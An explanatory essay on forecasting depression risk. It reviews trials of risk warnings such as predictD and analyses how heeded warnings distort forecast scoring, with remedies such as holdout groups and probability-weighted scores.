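For the trial described in *A personalized intervention to prevent depression in primary care* (Fernández, Mendive and colleagues, 2018), researchers approached 220 centres. They picked 70 at random from the 118 that were interested, with two family doctors in each. Assistants then drew patients at random from the 140 doctors' appointment lists. Of the 3,783 patients who agreed to take part, 457 had had major depression in the previous six months, and the other 3,326 entered the trial.

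An algorithm estimated each patient's chance of developing major depression in the next 12 months. It used 12 risk factors, which the researchers had selected from 39 candidates. Six describe the person or their past: sex, age, the combination of the two, education, physical abuse in childhood and probable earlier depression. The other six describe the present: physical health, mental health, dissatisfaction with unpaid work, dissatisfaction with life at home, serious problems among people close to them, and use of medication for stress, anxiety or depression. In earlier tests, the algorithm had an AUC of 0.82.

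In half of the centres, the doctors attended a workshop of 10 to 15 hours and then told each patient their risk and the factors behind it. They did this at the start and after 6 and 12 months, in meetings that lasted 5 to 15 minutes and were generally longer for patients at higher risk. At each meeting, the doctor and patient worked on a plan to deal with those factors. Patients also received a booklet with advice on matters such as exercise and sleep. In the other centres, the doctors received no training and no information about their patients' risk, and carried on as usual.

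Every six months for a year and a half, interviewers who didn't know which group a patient was in used a structured diagnostic interview to check for new cases of major depression.

### A fall of two percentage points

Bellón, Conejo-Cerón and colleagues (2016) reported in *Intervention to prevent major depression in primary care* that after 18 months, 7.39% of patients in the warned group had developed major depression, compared with 9.40% under usual care. The difference is 2.01 percentage points, or a reduction of about 21%. At that rate, doctors would have to give the programme to about 50 patients to prevent one case.

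The difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 4.18 percentage points to an increase of 0.16, and the P-value was 0.070, so a programme with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The researchers had based the trial's size on a much bigger effect, assuming that 12% of patients would become depressed under usual care and 7% with the programme.

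Some signs suggest that the effect was real. I.M. Matters' *Communication of individual risk factors to patients shows small potential* (2016) reports that the reduction seemed to grow over time, and that it was 2.17 points in an analysis that adjusted for more differences between the patients, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. But depression was lower in the warned group in only five of the seven cities and about equal in the other two. The researchers concluded that their programme "may not yet be ready for widespread use".

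The group is less cautious in its later papers. Moreno-Peral, Conejo-Cerón and colleagues (2019), in *Family physicians' views on participating in prevention of major depression*, state simply that the programme reduced depression by 21%. Moreno-Peral, Campos-Paíno and colleagues (2026), in *Toward personalized interventions for preventing depression in primary care*, say that it has "demonstrated effectiveness" and put the reduction at 23%. The trial supports a weaker claim, that the programme probably prevented some depression but may have prevented none.

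A later analysis of anxiety gave a clearer result. Among the 2,998 patients who had no anxiety disorder at the start, 10.4% of the warned group developed one within 18 months, compared with 13.1% under usual care. This difference was statistically significant (P = 0.029), but only after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk at the start. The programme was also designed to prevent depression, and the researchers had included the anxiety measure in their published plan but not in the trial's public registration. A higher percentage of patients had agreed to take part in the centres that gave warnings (76% against 69%), so the two groups may have differed from the beginning.

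Even a small effect can be worth having if the programme is cheap. Fernández and colleagues put the cost of the programme itself at €4.79 per patient. They estimated an 83–89% chance that it was worth its total cost, including doctors' time and other health care, if a health service would pay €10,000 for an extra year of life in full health, or 94–96% at €30,000. The estimated gain was only 0.03 of such a year per patient and could have been zero. They judged the warning by its effect on people's health, which is the standard used in the fourth view.

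### What the warning costs in accuracy

The trial's figures can be used to estimate how much worse a forecaster would score because people acted on her warning. Suppose she correctly tells a group of such patients that they have a 9.40% risk if nothing is done, and the programme then lowers the risk to 7.39%. The gap between the forecast and the final risk adds 0.0201², or about 0.0004, to her squared error. For the hundred people whose risk fell from 60% to 20%, the gap added 0.4², or 0.16. That is about 400 times as much, because the fall in risk was about 20 times as large and the added error is the square of the fall.

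Her total squared error actually improves when the patients respond. If p is the no-action forecast and r is the final risk, the expected squared error is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r) = p² + (1 − 2p)r.

A lower final risk means a lower error when p is below 50%, because 1 − 2p is then positive, and a higher error when p is above 50%. A successful warning therefore reduces the error of a forecaster who says 9.40%, since she expects most people to stay well and the warning helps more of them do so. It increases the error of a forecaster who says 60%, since she expects most people to become unhappy and fewer of them do.

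With predictD's figures, a forecaster scored by squared error would have no reason to hold back a warning. Her expected error would be 0.069 if she gave the warning and it worked, but at least 0.085 if she kept quiet or gave a figure too low to prompt any action. A rival who predicted the final risk of 7.39% for the same patients would beat her, but only by 0.0004.

A more effective programme would worsen the forecaster's score more. Buntrock (2016) tested a guided online self-help course with 406 adults who had some symptoms of depression but not enough for a diagnosis. Within a year, 27% of those offered the course developed major depression, compared with 41% of those who received enhanced usual care. The trial tested the course rather than warnings, but it gives an idea of what would happen if a warning led everyone who heard it to take a course like this.

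| Case | Risk if nobody responds | Risk after the response | Error added by the gap | Total expected error, no response | Total expected error, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| predictD | 9.4% | 7.4% | 0.0004 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| Buntrock's self-help course | 41% | 27% | 0.02 | 0.242 | 0.217 |
| The hundred people | 60% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The added error is about 50 times as large for the self-help course as for predictD, but the forecaster's total still improves because the starting risk is below 50%. If only half of the people warned took the course, the average risk would fall by 7 points instead of 14, and the added error would be 0.005, a quarter as large.

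The conflict between helping people and scoring well is therefore most serious when a person is more likely than not to become unhappy, effective help exists and nearly everyone takes it. Warnings of depression usually concern risks below 50%, because doctors give them to people who are currently well. A pilot study of a later version of predictD admitted only patients with a predicted risk of at least 15%, and their average predicted risk was still only 34.5%. Forecasts of broader outcomes, such as low life satisfaction in a group that is already struggling, could pass 50% much more easily.

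The figure of 0.0004 also depends on treating every patient as average. The whole two-point fall could instead have come from one patient in twenty, each with a high risk that fell by 40 points. If the forecaster had given everyone their correct individual risk before the fall, the average added error would be 0.05 × 0.16, or 0.008. This is 20 times the figure for a uniform fall, although the same number of people would become depressed. The forecaster would still score well overall, but she would score badly on the patients she had helped most.

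### What an auditor would notice

Checking calibration would reveal the effect of the warnings more easily than looking only at squared error, but it would require many patients. If a family doctor gives 100 people a risk of 9.40% and the programme works as it seemed to in Spain, about 7 of them will become depressed instead of 9. Chance often moves such a count by two or three, so an auditor could not fairly conclude that the doctor's forecasts were too high. If a national programme gave 100,000 people the same risk, there would be about 7,400 cases instead of 9,400, and the forecasts would clearly look too high by more than a quarter.

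Even an error of that size can cause the retraining problem that made the clinic with 100 therapy places help the wrong group. Suppose a service offers a prevention plan to everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%, and the plan lowers each person's risk by 21%. After retraining, someone whose risk without help is 12% will get a forecast of about 9.5% and no offer of help. Everyone else whose risk without help is between 10% and about 12.7% will also lose the offer.

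predictD produced the information needed to avoid this mistake. The researchers calculated a risk at the start for patients in both groups, but under usual care neither doctors nor patients heard it. In that group, a comparison of forecasts with outcomes tests the algorithm itself. In the warned group, the same comparison also picks up the effect of the programme. The trial's main question was how many people became depressed, however, and its headline results compare the rates of depression in the two groups, not the accuracy of the forecasts.

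### A warning that comes with help

In predictD, the doctors who gave the forecasts also had special training, spent extra time with their patients and made plans with them. The two-point difference therefore measures the combined effect of the forecasts and these other changes. Because neither group received only a warning, any one part could have caused most of the difference.

The doctors' accounts show that the parts were closely connected. Moreno-Peral and colleagues interviewed 67 of the 70 doctors who had delivered the programme, before any of them knew how well it had worked. The doctors generally considered it important and useful to discuss the risk factors, especially those a patient could change, and found this a good way to start a deeper conversation about the patient's emotional problems. One thought that patients were most grateful for the advice. Others booked longer appointments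 or brought in a social worker. Several found the risk itself hard to communicate, and one said that patients sometimes didn't understand what it meant to be at risk of depression.

Some of the doctors preferred to tell patients that their risk was low, moderate or high instead of giving a percentage. These labels matter for scoring because they depend on cut-offs. In the later pilot study, the researchers described a risk of 20–30% as high and anything above 30% as very high. A forecaster who changed 30.1% to 29.9% would hardly affect her squared error, but a patient who heard only the label would be told "high" instead of "very high".

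Researchers would need four groups to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the help. The table below gives hypothetical numbers of people who become depressed in each group of 1,000.

| | No extra help | Extra help offered |
|---|---|---|
| Not told their risk | 200 | 150 |
| Told their risk | 195 | 120 |

The warning alone prevents 5 cases and the help alone prevents 50, but together they prevent 80, because people who know they are at risk are more likely to use the help. A trial designed like predictD compares a group that gets both (120 cases) with a group that gets neither (200 cases). It would find a large effect, but it wouldn't show that the warning achieves very little by itself, or that adding the warning where help is already available reduces cases from 150 to 120.

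The right comparison for scoring depends on what the forecaster meant by "if nothing is done". If she forecast 20%, meaning the risk with no warning or extra help, the risk has fallen by 8 points and the added error is 0.0064. If everyone was offered the help anyway and she forecast 15%, the risk has fallen by 3 points and the added error is 0.0009.

*The impact of a coach-guided personalized depression risk communication program* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a Canadian trial that makes a different comparison from predictD's. Both groups learn their own risk of depression, but the intervention group also receives a report that explains what contributes to the risk and suggests ways to lower it. A coach goes through the report with each person in that group by phone or video, at the start and again after three months. The coaches don't provide therapy, but they help people understand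 the report and choose steps they feel able to take. The researchers planned to recruit 500 men and 500 women at high risk, defined as at least 6.5% for men and 11.2% for women, which are the cut-offs for the riskiest fifth of each sex in Canada.

In the table, this would compare 195 with 120. It can show whether explanation and coaching make a warning more useful, but not whether hearing the warning leaves people better off. Wang and colleagues chose this control group partly because an earlier trial of theirs had found that disclosing the risk did no psychological harm and reduced distress. If disclosure helps by itself, both groups will benefit, and the difference between them will understate what the warning and the coaching achieve together. Recruitment was due to end around August 2025, so the last 12-month interviews would take place around August 2026.

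A much larger Spanish trial, PredictPlusPrevent, has a similar design. Tundra Space's *Universal Prevention of Depression and Anxiety in the General Population*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 9,000 planned participants and a completion date of March 2028. The control group will receive information from the risk algorithms and 24 self-help booklets, so the trial will test whether a personalised programme does better than a warning with general advice.

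Alarms used in psychotherapy let researchers test a warning when help is already in place. Some services ask clients to complete a questionnaire at every session and use software to compare their progress with that of earlier clients. The software marks clients who are falling behind as "not on track" so their therapists can try something else. Researchers can run the software for every client but show the results to only half of the therapists. Any difference in outcomes then comes from the alarm and what the therapists do about it. The clients whose alarms nobody saw also show how accurate the alarms are when they have no influence. If 40% of these clients got worse, compared with 30% of those whose therapists saw the alarm, an accurate forecast of 40% would have an added error of 0.01 in the second group. But if the therapists who see the alarms also receive instructions on what to do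 next, the trial again tests a warning and help together.

### When the forecast is also the result

The predictD team later developed an app called e-predictD. *A personalized intervention to prevent depression in primary care* (Bellón, Rodríguez-Morejón and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which patients with a predicted risk of at least 10% see that risk on their phones. One example screen shows 38%, with buttons that explain what the number means and what the patient can do. The designers required every piece of information to come with a suggestion, so the app never gives a warning alone. It then recommends some of eight self-guided courses, on subjects such as sleep, exercise and solving problems, and the patient discusses them with a family doctor. The control group gets a similar-looking app that sends only a weekly message about health, with no mention of personal risk.

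The researchers hoped to cut depression over 12 months from 20% to 11.2%, a much larger effect than predictD's. With that effect, an accurate no-action forecast would have an added error of 0.0077, about 19 times the figure for predictD but only a twentieth of the figure for the hundred people. The forecaster's total error would fall from 0.16 to 0.11.

The trial's main outcome is a diagnosis of major depression, but its secondary outcomes include the predicted risk, which the app recalculates every three months. An updated forecast is useful to a patient who wants to know her current risk, but it is much weaker as evidence that the programme has worked, because the predicted risk can fall without any change in her actual chance of becoming depressed.

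The pilot study shows how this might happen. Moreno-Peral and colleagues followed 56 patients of six doctors for three months. The average predicted risk fell from 34.5% to 26.2%, which was barely statistically significant. Depressive symptoms did not improve. The average PHQ-9 score rose from 8.8 to 9.6, a small change that could easily be due to chance. Patients used the app for a median of only six days, while the researchers had expected about 45.

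Part of the explanation may be that the patients' mental quality of life improved, since the algorithm uses it to calculate risk. Their anxiety also fell, so some of them may really have been better off. But the study had no control group, and it admitted people because their predicted risk was high. Some of them probably first answered the questions during an unusually bad week, and their predicted risk would have fallen by the next assessment whatever they did.

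Another problem is that the algorithm counts recent medication for stress, anxiety or depression as a sign of higher risk, because people who take it are more likely to have been unwell. A patient who stops taking antidepressants will therefore have a lower predicted risk six months later, even if stopping has made a relapse more likely. The same error made blood pressure tablets look harmful in the New Zealand heart model. A clinic paid for reducing predicted risk could earn more by encouraging patients to stop taking antidepressants.

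The full e-predictD trial can test whether a lower forecast means less depression, because it includes diagnostic interviews at 6 and 12 months. The pandemic disrupted recruitment, and the trial enrolled 633 patients of a planned 720. In 2023, Bellón and colleagues described it as active but no longer recruiting. According to the 2026 paper on the pilot study, a randomised trial still needs to confirm the improvements. A trial of a workplace version, planned for 3,160 employees, also has predicted risk as an outcome, according to Veeva's *Personalized prevention of depression in the workplace*. If predicted risk falls in these trials while the number of diagnoses stays the same, the programmes will have improved people's answers to the algorithm's questions without preventing depression.

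## Does being told of a risk change how people feel?

In the predictD trial, doctors told patients their risk of depression and then helped them lower it, so the trial can't show the effect of hearing the risk alone. Hearing it might make a patient feel worse, because someone she trusts expects her to become depressed, or better, because she had feared something worse. A wellbeing warning can therefore change the mood it predicts before the person does anything in response. Weather and traffic forecasts don't have this problem. A traffic forecast changes which road drivers take, but not how fast a given number of cars can move along it.

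The direct effect of a warning is any change in wellbeing caused by hearing the forecast, apart from the actions it prompts.

### Five points of worry

Suppose the hundred people with the sharp threshold hear "60% if you carry on, 20% if you have therapy", and the worry this causes raises everyone's risk by five percentage points, whether or not they have therapy. They all go to therapy, and 25 become unhappy instead of 20. The 20% forecast would have been right for people who had therapy without hearing it, but the worry it causes raises its expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.19.

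Worry of this kind breaks forecast-invariance, the condition that kept action-indexed forecasts accurate after they were announced. If the worry always adds five points, the forecaster can announce 65% and 25% and be right about both. If it grows with the announced risk, she has to find a fixed point for each action. For example, if every 12 points of announced risk add one point of real risk, a forecast of 60% for carrying on leads to a risk of 65%, and a forecast of 65% leads to 65.4%. The forecast that comes true is about 65.5%.

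The risk if nothing is done is now 60% for someone who never hears the warning and 65% for someone who hears it.

| Direct effect of the warning | Unhappy if all 100 go to therapy | Unhappy if 50 go | Unhappy if nobody goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Worry adds 5 points | 25 | 45 | 65 |
| Reassurance removes 5 points | 15 | 35 | 55 |

Without a warning, 60 of the hundred people become unhappy. A warning that worries people still helps on balance if at least 13 of the hundred go to therapy, since each person who goes lowers the expected number of unhappy people by 0.4. But if therapy cut the risk by only four points, the warning would do net harm even if everyone went. The two-point fall in predictD already accounts for any harm from worry, because the researchers counted every patient who became depressed after hearing the forecast.

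Scoring by accuracy can reward a forecaster for frightening people. Suppose severe cases have a 90% risk without therapy, and a bleak forecast raises it to 95%. A forecaster who says 95% is then right, and her expected squared error is 0.048, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast that leaves the risk at 90%. A utility score has the opposite effect. If a forecast of 60% leaves a hundred people five points worse off and a forecast of 99% leaves them ten points worse off, the forecaster's expected score is 0.75 for the first and 0.70 for the second, so exaggerating scores lower than telling the truth.

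### Canadians who learned their risk

A trial in Canada tested telling people their risk of depression, with very little added. The researchers recruited 358 men and 354 women at high risk of a major depressive episode in the next four years and followed them for 12 months. Unlike in the later coaching trial by Wang and colleagues, only the intervention group learned their personal risk, while the control group received general information about mental health. According to *Users' perceptions about receiving personalized depression risk information* (Eccles, Nadouri and colleagues, 2021), people heard their score at the end of each telephone interview, so the last score came too late to affect the last set of answers.

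Distress on the K10 fell further among people who learned their risk, according to *Does providing personalized depression risk information lead to increased psychological distress* (2020). The difference at 12 months was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 2.23). This is almost certainly 1.17 points on the K10, which would be a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper's abstract labels the figure "d", which usually means a difference in standard deviations, but a difference of 1.17 standard deviations would be enormous, and the interval is far too wide for that unit. With about 600 people remaining, an interval around a standardised difference would extend roughly 0.16 on each side, whereas this one extends about 1.05.

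That is a small benefit, but the researchers were looking for harm and didn't find any. The people who learned their risk also reported less difficulty with activities at home and at work or school, and there was no sign that they missed more work.

The figure of 1.17 comes only from people who completed the trial. If some participants found their score upsetting and stopped answering the phone, the result would look better than it should. The participants were also unusually willing. The survey firm dialled nearly 96,000 numbers to recruit just over 700 people, and more than 93% of participants wanted to know their risk. A university that sends warnings to students who never asked for them can't assume those students will react the same way.

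Some of the fall in distress may also have come from what people did after learning their risk, rather than from the news itself. They reported doing more to help themselves, on a questionnaire about 14 strategies such as exercising, eating well and talking to someone supportive. The effect was small, at 0.16 standard deviations, but reached 0.35 among people who described their health as fair or poor. The news could even have been slightly upsetting, with the benefits of self-help outweighing it.

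Another explanation is that people were relieved by the figure they were given. Before disclosing anyone's predicted risk, the researchers asked people how likely they thought they were to get depression in the next four years. Warner, Nannarone and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between depression risk perception and self-help behaviours*, found that 47.5% of the men and 59.6% of the women overestimated their risk by more than 10 percentage points, while 22.8% of the men and 18.7% of the women underestimated it by that much. The median predicted risk was about 16% for men and 24% for women, so a man who had expected a 50% risk would probably have learned that his risk was lower than he thought.

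If this explanation is right, the direct effect depends on the gap between the forecast and what the person already believed. A forecast of 24% could comfort a woman who had expected a higher risk and alarm one who had expected a lower risk. Researchers could check this by comparing how distress changed among people who had overestimated their risk and people who had underestimated it. The explanation would also mean that the Canadian result holds only for accurate numbers, because exaggerated numbers would remove the relief.

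Eccles and colleagues interviewed 40 people from the group that learned their risk. None said that learning it had harmed them. One woman had decided to change some things in her life and felt good when her score went down, while others said the number made no difference. A few worried about other people, especially anyone who was already low or had nobody to turn to. But the interviewees had all stayed in the trial for a year and heard their score every time, so they were the people least likely to have found it distressing.

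### A shorter trial in Australia

Choi, Ho and colleagues, in *The impact of communicating personal mental ill-health risk*, randomly divided 355 Australian users of a mood-monitoring app into three groups. One group saw their current risk of mental ill-health, another saw the risk they could achieve, and the third saw no risk information. They then compared the groups' distress on the K10 scale after four weeks.

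They used a non-inferiority design, which sets a margin in advance for how much worse one group could do without causing concern, then tests whether the results rule out anything beyond it. This design suits a warning that might do harm. An ordinary trial tests whether two groups differ, and a small one may miss a difference simply because it is small, so finding no significant harm supports a much weaker claim than showing that any harm is smaller than the margin.

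Both groups passed, with estimated effects close to zero (0.19 points for current risk and −0.09 for achievable risk). But 64% of the follow-up data were missing, which leaves roughly 43 people in each group, and each confidence interval extended nearly three points in both directions. The intervals easily include both the Canadian improvement of 1.17 points and a worsening of the same size.

Choi and colleagues also filled in the missing answers statistically, in 100 ways. The group that saw their current risk passed in 98 of the resulting datasets, and the other group passed in all 100. This method predicts the missing answers from the information people did give, so it can't account for people who left because the warning upset them unless that information gives some sign of their distress. Choi and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and call for a larger trial.

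### Told that depression was in their genes

Experiments with false genetic results are less reassuring. In *Testing Positive for a Genetic Predisposition to Depression Magnifies Retrospective Memory*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2017) recruited 288 American adults online for one experiment and 599 for another. Participants took a sham genetic test, which Yale Scientific describes as a kit with mouthwash and a paper strip that changed color on the tongue. The researchers then told some participants, chosen at random, that they had a genetic predisposition to depression, and told others that they didn't or that they had a predisposition to a different disorder.

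Everyone then rated their symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. People who had just been told they were predisposed to depression generally reported more symptoms. *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* (Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom, 2025), a review of such studies, gives average scores of 13.91 for people told they had the predisposition and 11.09 for people told they didn't. People told they were prone to high blood pressure also reported fewer symptoms than people told they were prone to depression, so bad news in general doesn't explain the result.

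People heard the news after the two weeks were over, so it must have changed what they remembered or were willing to report, not how they had felt.

The news can also affect what people expect. In another experiment that Kaya and colleagues review, researchers gave people false results, and those who believed they had the predisposition felt less able to manage future bad moods. Feeling that way could make a forecast self-fulfilling if it stopped someone from seeking help. But the researchers couldn't find out whether this happened, because they had to tell everyone the truth soon afterwards.

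In *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026) also looked for effects on the body. They gave 76 healthy young adults a false DNA result before a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of two unsmiling judges. One group heard that their genes made them highly sensitive to stress, a second that their sensitivity was low, and a third that their sensitivity was low but their risk of diabetes was high.

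The people told they were sensitive to stress felt about 0.7 standard deviations more restless immediately afterwards than those in the second group. At the end of the session they were also more concerned about their results, averaging 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 and 1.9 in the other groups. But the news had no detectable effect on their mood, and their heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones responded to the interview much as everyone else's did.

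Vogel and colleagues also did not find the memory distortion that Lebowitz and Ahn had found. Participants described their stress over the previous three months both before and after hearing the result, and their answers hardly changed. The questions were about stress rather than depression, so this was not a close replication, and with only about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

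In *Effects of Social Exclusion on Cognitive Processes*, Baumeister, Twenge and Nuss (2002) falsely told some students that a personality test showed they were likely to end up alone. These students did worse on reasoning tests than students told they would have many accidents, and changes in mood didn't explain the difference. If the effect is real, a mood questionnaire could miss some of the harm a bleak forecast does. But these were small laboratory experiments, and many social psychology findings from that period have not replicated.

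### A number, a gene and a fate

The form of the message may explain why the Canadians felt no worse while people in the genetic experiments did. "You have a 24% risk in the next four years" leaves room for a good outcome, whereas "You have a genetic predisposition to depression" can sound like a permanent fact about who you are. According to *Impacts of Learning One's Own Genetic Susceptibility to Mental Disorders*, people become pessimistic because they wrongly believe that genes are unchangeable and define their identity. "You will end up alone" sounds even more final, since it mentions neither a probability nor anything a student could do.

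Some experiments tested whether changing the message mattered. Kaya and colleagues describe a short video explaining that the effects of genes on depression can change. It made people with symptoms of depression less pessimistic and more confident that they could manage future episodes, and both improvements lasted at least six weeks. But a video did not remove the difference in remembered symptoms that Lebowitz and Ahn found.

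The studies differ in other ways. Researchers assigned the false results at random, so they came as a surprise, whereas many of the Canadians must have had some idea of their risk from their own history. The genetic experiments measured reactions within minutes, and the Canadian trial measured them after months, when any initial shock might have worn off.

Results from real genetic tests suggest that calling a risk "genetic" isn't enough to cause lasting harm. In *Viewing direct-to-consumer genetic test results for depression risk is psychologically well tolerated*, Berns, Dhamija and colleagues (2025) followed customers of the testing company 23andMe whose genes put them at raised risk of depression, 361 who looked at this result and 556 who did not. Symptoms, measured with an eight-question version of the PHQ-9, changed by almost the same amount in both groups, with a difference of 0.17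 points in favour of those who looked. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.59 points better to 0.24 points worse, so any average harm was probably small on the 24-point scale.

However, these customers chose whether to look at their result, and people who expected to be upset may have stayed away. 23andMe also has a commercial interest in the answer, and its researchers took part in the study. The study, *Does Knowing You Have a Genetic Risk for Depression* (2025), reports that people took the second survey up to six months after seeing their result, so it could have missed distress in the first week.

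In an earlier study in Kaya and colleagues' review, researchers offered people their real result for a gene involved in regulating serotonin, and two thirds asked for it. Of those, 92% were pleased to have learned it and nobody regretted it. But people with the supposedly high-risk version reported more distress than the others, and still did three months later. Later research has cast doubt on whether this gene affects depression in the way scientists then believed, so some of these people may have been worrying about a result that had little to do with their risk.

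People seem to expect more harm than most of these studies have found. In a survey that Kaya and colleagues cite, 46.6% thought that learning of a high genetic risk would bring on a mental illness. But 85.7% said it would motivate them to seek psychological help, so many people evidently expected both. The survey asked about an imaginary test, and people don't always do what they say they would.

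The evidence favours forecasts that include something a person can do. "60% if you carry on, 20% if you have therapy" gives the same bad news as "60% if nothing changes", but also gives a reason for hope. The Australian group that saw their achievable risk received something close to the "20% if you have therapy" part. They did no better than the group that saw their current risk, but too few people remained in the trial to expect to detect a difference.

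### Feeling worse, or answering differently

Suppose a warning changes nobody's mood but leads five more people in every hundred to remember enough bad days to pass the cut-off on a depression questionnaire. The records would be the same as if the warning had made those five people depressed. A forecaster paid by results would lose the same amount of money in either case, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the warning had caused depression.

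Answers can also err in the other direction. In *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024) asked people to imagine an event such as the end of their relationship. Participants estimated how happy they would feel two months later, on a scale from 1 to 7, and what answer they would give if a survey asked them. The gap between the two numbers measures how much people expect to misreport their happiness.

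People expected that after a break-up they would say they were 0.57 points happier than they really felt. Nearly half expected to overstate their happiness, and only 13% expected to understate it. The average expected overstatement was 0.49 points after the death of a loved one, but there was essentially no gap after a promotion or landing a dream job. People who had recently been through a break-up said they would have overstated their happiness at the time by a similar amount, 0.61 points on average, although there were only 90 of them.

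To test whether people can predict their own dishonesty, Andreoni and colleagues asked 202 people to toss a coin ten times and paid them ten cents for every head they reported. Honest reports would average about 5 heads, but the actual average was 5.59. Another 212 people, who only read a description of the task, predicted reports that averaged 5.57. Their predictions were very accurate, but lying about a coin for a few cents is quite different from hiding grief. The gap between how happy people said they would feel and how happy they would say they were also depended on the order of the questions. For an imagined break-up, the gap was 0.77 points when people first said how they would feel, and 0.38 when they first said how they would answer.

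Wellbeing forecasts are hard to score because people hide unhappiness most after the kind of event that causes it. Suppose 60 of 100 people are unhappy after a bad year, as forecast, but 10 of them hide it by giving an answer just above the cut-off. The record shows 50 unhappy people, so a correct forecast of 60% looks ten percentage points too high.

A randomised trial removes part of this problem, because if people in both groups overstate their happiness equally, the difference between the groups is still correct. That difference is wrong only if the warning itself changes how people answer, and Andreoni and colleagues didn't study warnings. Someone told she is at high risk might feel freer to admit she is struggling, or might want to show that she has coped. The Canadians knew whether they had received a personal score and rated their own distress, so a wish to report progress could account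 for some of their 1.17 points. But if the warning also made them remember more symptoms, as Lebowitz and Ahn's results would suggest, the real improvement was larger than the reported one.

Kaya and colleagues suggest that clinicians record a patient's symptoms before disclosing a genetic result, and also ask family or friends about them. Recording symptoms first keeps the result from biasing the starting measurement, but not the one a year later. Asking family or friends helps only if they don't know the forecast. *Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms* reports three experiments in which people read about a character with mild depression. Readers, including practising clinicians, were more likely to remember the symptoms as severe if the description mentioned a genetic predisposition. An interviewer who knows about the warning may therefore add her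 own error. Keeping the warning from her, as the predictD researchers did, prevents that error, but she must still rely on the memory of a patient who has heard the forecast.

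## Can forecasts for the course not taken be checked?

A no-action forecast becomes hard to check when people heed it, though heeding it doesn't make it wrong. If all hundred people go to therapy, nobody sees how they would have fared without it.

A forecast for the course not taken can't be checked for one person, who either has therapy this year or doesn't. For a group, the outcomes of other people can indicate what would probably have happened. An auditor can withhold the warning from some people at random and see how they fare, or find people in existing records who didn't act and make assumptions about why they didn't.

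### Withholding the warning at random

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 60% risk of becoming unhappy, therapy would cut that risk to 20%, and everyone who hears a warning goes to therapy. The forecaster makes a forecast for each person but tells only 900 of them. She picks the other 100 by lottery as a holdout group. About 60 of the 100 become unhappy, compared with about 180 of the 900.

An auditor can now tell a heeded warning from a wrong one. If the risk had been 20% all along and therapy did nothing, about 20 people in the holdout group would have become unhappy, and a count of 60 would almost never occur by chance.

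The exact risk is less certain. The standard error of a share q among n people is √(q(1 − q)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the auditor can put the no-action risk at 60%, give or take about 10 points. Halving the margin would take 400 people instead of 100.

Withholding the warning leaves 40 of the 100 people unhappy who would otherwise have stayed well. If a programme is less effective, withholding it harms fewer people, but the auditor needs a larger group. To measure predictD's 9.4% risk to within two percentage points, a health service would have to withhold the programme from about 820 people. That would lead to about 16 more cases of depression, if the programme works as well as it seemed to.

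A holdout group also restores the condition that makes squared error a proper scoring rule, because a forecast that nobody hears can't change the outcome. A forecaster, human or AI, scored only on the holdout group therefore does best by stating what she believes.

However, some people in the group will find help anyway, so the group's outcomes measure the risk under usual care instead of the risk without therapy. They also can't capture any direct effect of hearing the warning.

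### When withholding is defensible

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, admit that holdout groups appear "ethically tenuous" but argue that not using one is often unethical. Developers have to update a model as the population changes. If they retrain it on people it has already helped, its forecasts become wrong for everyone, whereas a holdout group confines the harm to the people in it.

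The clinic that gave its 100 therapy places to the wrong group every second year averaged 60 unhappy people a year. Suppose it had instead withheld the forecasts for 25 people in the riskier group each year, given their places to the other group, and retrained its model only on people who had no therapy. It would have had about 55 unhappy people every year, as long as the 25 results showed which group was at higher risk, which they nearly always would.

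The case for a holdout group gets stronger as the population grows. Under some simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total loss from using one can grow only as fast as N^(2/3), where N is the number of people. With eight times as many people, the total loss is then four times as large and the loss per person is half, whereas the loss per person from a model that stays wrong for everyone is the same at any population size.

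Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Women in the holdout group would get no score at their first scan, but doctors would still treat them according to the best practice available without it. Some women who needed aspirin would probably not get it.

Withholding a wellbeing warning is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps, as was the case before predictD. It is also easy to defend when help is scarce. If a clinic has 900 therapy places for 1,000 people at equal risk, 100 will go without however it chooses, and a lottery doesn't increase that number. People can also agree to the lottery in advance, as trial participants do.

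A holdout group is much harder to defend when someone seems to be in danger. If a student reports suicidal thoughts, somebody should contact her even if the lottery put her in the holdout group. But a service that excludes such students from the group learns nothing about how much risk the people it most wants to protect would face without action. A service could store people's answers and calculate the holdout group's forecasts only at the end of the year. That would spare staff the awful position of knowing about a high risk and keeping quiet, but a student in danger would still get no help.

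### Dividing a score by the chance of the action

A holdout group can test the forecast for doing nothing, but a forecaster who makes a forecast for every action may still want to influence which one people choose. The forecaster who talked the lonely student out of moving in with her sister could do so because nobody tested her forecast for that move. Suppose the student now chooses by lottery, with a 90% chance of taking the option that looks better and a 10% chance of taking the other. If the forecaster is honest, her expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.09, or about 0.20. If she lies, it is about 0.14, so lying still earns the better score, although she now risks being exposed.

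Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solve this problem by dividing each score by the probability of the action that was taken. If action a has probability d and the forecast for it has an expected squared error of e, it contributes

d × (e/d) = e

to the forecaster's expected total. The probability cancels out, so she gains nothing by making one action more likely than another. If she tells the student the truth, her expected total is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30. If she lies about the sister's house, it is 0.72.

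The rule works only if every action has some chance of being taken, and Chen and colleagues prove that every other rule needs this condition too. If an action has no chance of being taken, two forecasters who disagree only about what it would lead to will expect the same score from any given forecast, so no rule can give each of them a reason to state their own belief.

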